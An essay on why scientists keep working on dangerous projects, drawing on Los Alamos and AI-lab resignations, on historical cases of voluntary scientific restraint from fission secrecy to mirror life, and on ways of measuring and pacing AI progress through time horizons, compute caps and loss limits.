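In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote some forty years later, Rotblat reports why colleagues who had also joined the project because of Germany said they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought that these scientists together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their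 work.

Rotblat's account shows that curiosity can keep scientists on a project after their original reason for joining is gone, but we can't use it to estimate how common each motive was. He was classifying motives from his memory of conversations, some of them held long after the war, and after he asked to leave, security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone.

A letter written at the time supports him. In early July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard sought support for his objections to immediate military use of the bomb. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, answered that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and had worked on the project "because the problems interested me". He added that he could not claim to have acted from duty, since duty might keep him out of such work but could never get him into it against his inclinations.

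Decades later, Teller gave the opposite account. In an interview clip broadcast by PBS, he recalls that he would have preferred pure science, "but this had to be done". The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2012) compares the letter with his later accounts and describes those accounts as a revision towards the history he may have wanted. The letter is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew how things would turn out and because it does not flatter him. If other scientists' memories changed in the same direction, postwar accounts make curiosity look less important than it was.

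Staying was also easier than leaving. According to an oral history at the Nuclear Museum, Los Alamos was so isolated that even a day trip was hard to arrange, and Oppenheimer ran the laboratory in a way that kept people there. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could disprove the accusation, but he still had to pretend that he was leaving out of worry for his wife, who was in Poland. Any colleagues who were waiting for someone else to leave on principle therefore had no way of knowing that he had done so.

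AI researchers can resign in public, which makes it easier for one departure to encourage another. But in one respect their position is harder than that of the scientists at Los Alamos. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay prompted by a film about Oppenheimer, points out that the bomb was a clear target, while the goals of AI are vague. The Los Alamos scientists could postpone the argument about consequences until after a planned test. Every new AI model answers some questions and raises others, so a researcher who plans to think about the consequences after succeeding may never reach that point.

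### Telling the motives apart

People who work on AI also give reasons other than curiosity. The physicist Michael Nielsen met a senior employee of an AI startup who thought humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI. Asked why they worked there, the employee replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) calls this an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several times, and says that people's justifications sometimes seem carefully thought out but too often self-serving.

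Each motive predicts something different about when a researcher would stop.

| Main reason for continuing | The researcher would stop if | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | a safer problem were just as interesting | Teller's letter of 1945 |
| Career | leaving did not harm it | Rotblat's colleagues who feared taking a stand |
| Money | staying no longer paid better | the startup employee with the house and car |
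| Loyalty | close colleagues left too | Oppenheimer's committee in 1950 |
| "Someone else will do it anyway" | rivals demonstrably stopped | Rotblat, who left when Germany gave up |
| "My team is the safest" | a more careful team took the lead | Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI |
| Hope of cures | a slower course promised the same cures | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind |

Loyalty kept Oppenheimer in his post as a committee chairman after he had lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb. In 1950 he asked several physicists whether he should step down in favor of someone else, since he had opposed the weapon. He testified that their general advice was "Let's all stick together as well as we can and don't resign".

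The belief that one's own team is the safest has a long history at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and the company has since presented itself as the more responsible developer, as Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Moving to a more careful company is some evidence that a researcher sincerely holds this belief, since someone motivated only by curiosity or pay could have stayed. But if the staff of five companies each think theirs is the safest, at least four groups are wrong, and the belief gives all five a reason to race.

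Some researchers continue because they hope AI will help find cures, and that hope is at least as old as the fear. At the conference where Hinton spoke of discovery, Hassabis, the chief founder of the AI company DeepMind, talked about building artificial scientists to deal with climate change, disease and poverty. Someone who works on AI for this reason might accept pacing if existing models, given more time, could do much of the medical research.

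Researchers' own explanations are a poor guide to which motive is strongest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings. In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. Someone in that state of mind would honestly report a low estimate of the risk, so a survey would suggest that optimism kept them working when the real motive was curiosity.

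Surveys that measure only how likely researchers think a catastrophe is also don't show why they continue. Two researchers can both answer 10% and continue for opposite reasons. It would be more useful to ask whether they would stop if every rival did. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 came close to answering that, but nobody has yet tested whether they would stop.

The dates of resignations would be even better evidence of why researchers stay. If money keeps them in their jobs, they should tend to leave soon after their shares vest and become theirs to keep. If curiosity keeps them there, they should tend to leave after finishing a large project. If rivalry does, they should tend to leave after a competitor pauses. Companies could check this in their own records, but outsiders mainly see the few departures that make the news.

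Knowing the mix of motives would help because reassurance works on only some of them. In the earlier stag hunt, where joint restraint was worth 4 and racing 3, a player had to be more than 75% sure that the other would hold back. If the players are two research teams and enjoyment of the work adds half a point to racing, each has to be more than 87.5% sure. If enjoyment adds more than a full point, racing is worth more than 4, and a team will race even if it is certain the other will hold back. The belief that a rival will go ahead anyway leaves the payoffs unchanged. It lowers a team's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, and good evidence about the rival can raise that estimate again.

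### Leaving and staying

Hinton left Google in 2023, ten years after selling it his company, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He now puts the chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026). He still thinks that curiosity drives researchers and short-term profit drives company owners, but he describes that curiosity differently than he did in 2015, when he weighed a worry against the pleasure of discovery and chose discovery. He now describes people absorbed in "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise what is in an image, who hardly consider the future of humanity.

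That may have been true of Hinton himself. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers him as an enthusiastic advocate of an unfashionable idea and doubts that even he saw where it would lead. Hinton's departure suggests that curiosity motivates researchers less when a danger seems near, but it is limited evidence, because by 2023 he had already made his discoveries and his reputation. In October 2026 he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

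Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, aged 27, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said that he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

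Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept a stake in OpenAI. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. His case shows that money does not keep every researcher from leaving, but it does not show how many stay because of it.

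According to Stanciuc, Coxon thinks his colleagues see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared that pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He also sensed "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, researchers sincerely believe that others would go ahead without them, but that belief is also convenient, and they may examine it less critically than they would a reason to stop.

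Others have left for various reasons. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the weeks after Coxon's announcement. Zoë Hitzig had left the same company in February 2026 over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A count of resignations would therefore overstate how many people left out of fear of extinction.

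A sceptic can explain why researchers continue by denying that their fears are real. Huamani notes that some people see talk of extinction as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, calls the rhetoric of Anthropic's staff "deranged" and complains that they describe a catastrophe and then declare that they have no interest in stopping. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. He gave up company shares, which is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

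Bengio's letter, addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work, asks staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. The case for staying depends heavily on the job. If a researcher who builds more capable models is easy to replace, resigning would slow the company very little, but that is no reason to stay, because the work would get done without them. If the researcher is hard to replace, leaving would slow the company down.

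Safety researchers have a stronger case for staying, because they can test models that outsiders never see. If they left, the remaining researchers would also be less worried on average. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 5%. The average estimate is 10%. If the 20 leave, it drops to 5% without anybody having changed their mind, and the more optimistic researchers are left to make the company's decisions. This case for staying assumes that managers act on what the worried researchers find. If a safety team's findings never delay a release, its work mostly helps the company's reputation.

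Leaving together could achieve much more than leaving alone, but it is itself a coordination problem. Suppose a company would slow down if 20 of its leading researchers left. Each worried researcher values that slowdown at 10 points and loses 2 points by leaving. A single resignation makes the difference only if exactly 19 others leave, so leaving for this reason is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 20%. It will usually be far lower. The researchers could solve this problem if each promised to leave only once 19 others had made the same promise, since nobody would then risk giving up a job without causing the slowdown.

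A person who resigns alone has to rely on publicity to have an effect. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. A researcher who left quietly, as Rotblat had to, would not have had that effect.

### Curiosity when AI does the research

Curiosity probably did more to start modern AI than it does to keep it going. When Hinton was promoting neural networks in 1983, few people had heard of him and most of the field was pursuing a different approach, so he had little reason to persist except that the idea excited him. Today, if a researcher loses interest and leaves, the company still has reasons to continue, because it has investors, competitors and a large payroll. The argument that AI may pass the safe limit depends on developers having strong reasons to continue, and rivalry and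 money would be enough even if nobody found the work interesting.

AI is also taking over some of the work that made AI research interesting. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an AI agent a small language model and let it test and adjust the model's training for two days without supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that he joined Anthropic two months later to build on that work. As agents like this improve, people who enjoy solving the problems themselves, as Teller did in 1945, will find less to enjoy. The agents will also let people who mainly want to know the answer, like Rotblat's colleagues waiting for the test, get it sooner and with less effort.

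Automation also reduces the researchers' bargaining power. If the company can give their work to AI agents, a threat by 20 of them to leave is no longer effective, and the executives and owners decide whether to continue. Fewer people would then have to agree to hold back, and smaller groups coordinated more easily in the laboratory experiments. But these are the people Hinton describes as working for short-term profit, and they would lose the most money by stopping.

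## When scientists agreed to hold back

Researchers who fear where their work is leading can carry on, resign, or agree with colleagues to leave certain experiments alone. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, April 2000) that scientists give up the most dangerous research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Only large governments could build nuclear weapons, which need rare materials, but Joy feared that small groups would be able to misuse these newer technologies.

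The legal scholar John McGinnis answered that voluntary abstention would fail because governments would press scientists to continue, profits would tempt them, and scientists could not know in advance which research would do harm. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked who would tell millions of cancer patients that work on new treatments had stopped because somebody might misuse it.

Scientists had jointly tried to hold back at least twice before Joy wrote, and they have tried at least three times since. In the table, recombinant DNA means DNA combined from different organisms. Mirror life means still-hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

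| Case | Who proposed restraint | Who could break it | What a breach would gain | How others would notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–1940 | A few refugee physicists | In practice, two laboratories at first | Credit, and money for nuclear power | The results would appear in a journal | Failed in 1939, succeeded in the United States in 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Leading users of the technique | Any laboratory that had learned it | A head start on new experiments | The scientist would publish | A pause of seven months, then safety rules |
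| Flu research, 2011–2014 | The researchers, later the US government | A few specialised laboratories | Publications and knowledge of dangerous strains | Papers and grant records | Two pauses, after which work resumed |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Scientific academies and conferences | Anyone with gene-editing skills and a fertility clinic | Fame for being first | Possibly not until after a birth | One scientist went ahead and went to prison |
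| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientists who included former supporters | Nobody yet | Knowledge, perhaps cheaper drugs | Papers and funding applications | No known attempt, and no formal ban |

### Fission: a secret that two laboratories could have kept

In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to stop Nazi Germany from seeing measurements of those neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs from letters and interviews how close Szilard came to keeping them secret.

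On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls proposing that nobody publish if fission proved to release neutrons. But by Weart's account the letter was tentative and mostly explained a cable that might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about the same research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

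Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. By the end of March, Szilard's circle had a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi, whose first response to secrecy had been "Nuts!", agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington also promised support.

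Joliot-Curie's group refused to withhold its results. They disliked secrecy on principle, and they feared losing credit and, with it, funding for nuclear power, which they thought much nearer than a bomb. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. A mistaken press report also made it look as if the Americans had already published the essential discovery. On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

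The French and Fermi both assumed that nuclear laboratories everywhere were working on this question. Weart finds that only the groups in Paris and New York were doing such experiments. If the French imagined ten rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, they would have put the chance that all ten did so at 35%. With the one rival they actually had, the chance would have been 90%. An accurate count of their rivals might have done more to persuade the French to keep quiet than an appeal to conscience.

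Szilard still wanted the Americans to withhold their results. He argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. Fermi was not convinced, and Columbia published too.

Secrecy succeeded a year later, in June 1940, as France was collapsing. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission, and a committee of physicists decided which to withhold. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. The government took no part. Szilard had already persuaded several colleagues to hold back results, and Columbia had kept secret Fermi's measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks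 publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

These physicists limited only what they published. Their research continued, and some of them later helped to build the bomb. Similarly, an AI company that keeps its methods secret may slow its rivals, but secrecy does not slow the company's own work.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause with a meeting at the end

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One might have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories, who included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two of the inventors of recombinant DNA technology, admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National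 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so universal compliance is hard to prove. But an academic would have gained from a forbidden experiment mainly by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach.

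In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and others, and replaced the pause with safety rules. The historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He says the scientists did not start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. The NIH issued its own rules in June 1976.

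Those rules came under strain once scientists were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to copy the insulin gene before its rivals, used material that the NIH had not yet certified. The public learned of it months later.

### Flu: pausing after the main result

In late 2011 the public learned that two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said the work would help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, while opponents feared an accident or an attack. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details but later withdrew most of its objections, and both papers appeared in 2012.

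In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. The two groups already had their main results when it began, so it could prevent only further experiments. The people who wanted to resume also decided when the pause should end.

The American government imposed a stricter pause in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped funding research that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous, and did not lift the pause until December 2017. The order also covered some work that seemed to have little to do with the danger, and officials had to exempt several projects. Scientists abroad who did not depend on American money could continue.

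### Gene-edited babies: one exception

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Many other people could have done the same and nearly all of them held back, so if his motives were as good as he said, this was an almost pure case of the unilateralist's curse.

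The professional agreement had gaps. A 2017 report from the American National Academies said trials might be permissible under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited it as support. Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself and evaded supervision, so no outside funder could have stopped him. Several American scientists knew about his plans and some objected privately, but none told the public.

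A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison in December 2019. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, had said that year that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. He Jiankui's breach did not start a rush, partly because doctors elsewhere lost nothing by continuing to hold back. A company that pauses while a rival builds a much stronger AI model may lose its customers, so restraint in AI would be less likely to survive the first breach.

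### Mirror life: stopping years in advance

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria depend on the usual shapes, so they might fail to recognise it, and it could then spread through people, animals and plants.

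In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation. The group, which included no immunologists, chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass told Ornes. Over the next five years, many of these researchers changed their minds. They took their worries to specialists in immunology and ecology, hoping to be proved wrong, but nobody found a mistake.

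In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent their creation, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders ruled out paying for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In 2026, an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly stated that "such organisms should never be created", according to the biosecurity newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

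As of July 2026, no group was known to be trying to make mirror life, and experts thought success would take another 10 to 30 years (Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But the restraint remains informal. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium even on work aimed directly at creating mirror life. He considered such a moratorium "a simple ask" (Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*). Several of those who issued the warning argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint must become lasting policy, because self-restraint would not stop a determined bad actor once the technology was ready.

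The harder dispute is about the steps before mirror life. Kate Adamala, a biologist who used to work towards mirror cells, would stop at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in China has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, replies that such a ribosome could greatly speed up drug discovery and that a living mirror cell is far beyond present science. Zhu compares an early moratorium to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

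Zhu proposes instead that governments wait to regulate until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so they would still have time to act. The plan is reasonable if governments can act in that time, but nobody knows how long it would be. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe hears from many people that it is too early to act, and asks what signs would show that it no longer was. Szilard met the same attitude in 1935 and predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

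Some scientists doubt the danger. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants disagreed widely about how immune systems would respond and called for research to narrow the disagreement. Safe experiments on separate mirror molecules could answer part of the question without anyone building an organism. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, which could help them notice an escape but not prevent it.

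### What made restraint hold

The number of capable groups mattered less than whether each group trusted the others and how much damage a single exception could do. Two laboratories failed to keep the fission secret, while a larger number kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium. One published neutron count ended the fission secret for everybody. Frontier AI is closer to fission in this respect, since one company's open-weight release or large lead changes the position of all the others. Unlike Joliot-Curie, however, the leading companies have a good idea of who their rivals are.

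Funders gave the biologists a means of enforcement. The NIH could make its safety rules a condition of its grants, and the 2014 pause on flu research worked entirely through funding. Funders of mirror life research withdrew while the work still depended on them. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors who want a return, and the fall in AI shares after company heads spoke of slowing down suggests that these investors would not welcome restraint. The few firms that make advanced chips or run huge data centres have leverage closer to that of the NIH, but they profit from selling more computing power, so a government would probably have to make them use that leverage.

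Commercial value is the biggest difference between these cases and AI. The meeting's summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), acknowledged that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, although scientists expected many. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, because chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without it. AI companies already have products to protect. They would probably accept a limit on something nobody sells yet, such as AI research with no human supervision, more easily than a limit on the coding tools their customers use every day.

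It also helped that the line was clear in 1974, when a biologist could read the descriptions of the two types of experiment and see whether a planned one was covered. The 2015 statement on gene editing instead set conditions that a determined scientist could claim to have met. Mirror life research has a natural boundary between mirror molecules, whose risks the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates as low, and self-replicating mirror life, whose risks it rates as extraordinarily high. At a 2026 panel on the subject, Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Swiss foundation GESDA, argued for narrow red lines over broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)).

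AI capabilities increase by degrees, so any line is partly arbitrary. A cap on the computing power used in training would be clear but only loosely related to danger. AI that does most AI research under human direction resembles the mirror ribosome in that it is valuable in itself and may be the last big step before recursive self-improvement. Biologists are arguing about the ribosome before anyone has built one, whereas AI companies have already automated much of their research.

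A longer pause is more likely to fail because every additional year gives somebody another chance to break it. Suppose each of ten groups has an independent 5% chance of breaking a moratorium in any year. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 26% over seven months but more than 99.9% over 20 years. Szilard's scheme had no end date, whereas Berg and colleagues asked for a pause with a meeting already planned, which also limited what anyone could lose by waiting.

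Pacing frontier AI could take years, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will take to develop. Developers might find it easier to agree to a series of short pauses, each with a review date and a test for resuming. But if the companies that want to resume also judge the test, they may resume too soon.

### Whether restraint cost the scientists much

A sceptic can object that the scientists in the successful cases gave up little. The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed some experiments by seven months. Breit's committee withheld papers during a war that most of the authors wanted the Allies to win, and it let them keep their claim to priority. Scientists cannot yet make the mirror life they have given up. On this view, people agree to hold back when they lose little by it, and we can learn nothing from these cases about an industry that would lose a great deal.

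Some of the scientists, however, gave up a good deal. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory postponed a plan by the graduate student Janet Mertz to put virus genes in bacteria, after colleagues raised safety concerns. Two years later Cohen and Boyer showed that bacteria could copy recombinant DNA, and patents on their method later earned their universities more than $200 million. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1974 that their moratorium might mean abandoning some worthwhile experiments. According to Distillations magazine, Berg said in 1977 that the moratorium had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would make the same choice again.

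Others gave up work that was central to their careers. In 1940, Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, held back his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Szilard thought young physicists who were not yet established should receive extra pay for such sacrifices. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* notes that Adamala had worked towards creating the cells she now opposes. Glass told Ornes that he began to feel ill when he realised that much of his work over the last 20 years might be helping to set up a catastrophe.

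These examples show that scientists sometimes hold back even when it means a real sacrifice. They do not show that a company would give up a large profit, since no company faced that choice in any of the five cases. One may eventually face it over mirror life. Glass told Zadeh that he could imagine a drug company promising to build it safely and keep it contained, and warned that "Perfect biocontainment is a myth."

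## How progress can pass a safe limit while its speed is officially controlled

The biologists of 1974 stopped two types of experiment outright, whereas pacing would let AI companies carry on more slowly. It would limit how fast AI models improve but not how capable they may become before the safeguards catch up, so every company could obey the rules and AI could still pass the safe limit.

### What slowing down buys

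METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

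A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months at the current speed and 19 months at half that speed.

Suppose the safe limit today is 167 hours. The table shows when AI would cross the limit if safeguards did not improve, and when it would cross it if they improved enough to double the limit every year.

| Speed of AI progress | Time per doubling | Crossing if the safe limit stays at 167 hours | Crossing if the safe limit doubles every year |
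|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.6 months | after 9.5 months | after 13.5 months |
| Half | 7.2 months | after 19 months | after 47 months |
| A quarter | 14.4 months | after 38 months | never |

Halving the speed of AI development only doubles the time before AI reaches the safe limit if safeguards stand still, but makes it three and a half times as long if they improve. With improving safeguards and a quarter of the speed, AI never reaches the limit. The case for pacing therefore depends on how much safety work gets done in the extra time. Nobody has measured the progress of safeguards in units like these, so a regulator could not work out what speed is slow enough.

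Halving today's speed would also only return progress to roughly its historical rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The current doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so half speed would lengthen it to about 220 days.

### How well anyone can measure speed and level

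METR (2026) explained in March how it calculated time horizons. It had about 230 tasks, which would take people anything from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically tried each task eight times. METR then fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 20% of the time on tasks of 108 hours. A company that wants dependable work cares most about the shorter tasks, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks should also care about the longer ones, since an attacker who fails can try again.

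The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong contributor, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current speed, the horizon takes more than four months to grow by that factor. So if the law set a limit of 167 hours, people could disagree for months about whether a model had crossed it. Whether the safeguards are adequate depends on the level of capability, which is harder to measure than the speed of progress.

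The method can also give a better model a lower score. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the calculated horizon from 12 hours to 9. A legal limit of 10 hours would therefore have prohibited the real model but allowed the strictly better hypothetical one.

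Even the measured speed of progress can be wrong if the tests change. METR's figure of 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks. Comparing it with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released about nine months earlier, would give a doubling time of nearly eight months instead of 3.6. The 12-hour estimate was itself very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March this already felt much too conservative to her.

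### Caps on computing power

The computation used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's capabilities. An inspector can estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run from the chips a developer uses and how long they run. A government might therefore forbid any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

A limit on computing operations loses force over time because developers keep finding methods that need fewer operations for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. Even if the gain were only threefold a year, the same result would need 1/27 as many operations after three years.

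To hold capability at a fixed level, the government would have to divide the cap by six every year. Its task would also get harder, because a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $500,000 in three years, and many more organisations could afford it.

Anthropic's models show how much progress a cap on computing power used in training can miss. The company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that number would not have restricted them. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power these models took, so they might have expected the cap to work.

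Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out new methods. Limiting all the computing power a company spends on research could therefore slow the algorithms down too. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if a company moves its chips to other work, it can move them back, and capabilities would then jump.

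### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring what training produces instead of what goes into it. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of its training text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of about 0.69, for example, corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because it is the logarithm of another common measure, perplexity.

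More computing power and better algorithms both lower the loss, so a developer can't get round a limit on loss by training more efficiently. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use the measure to set shared safety standards. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit to stop at an agreed limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

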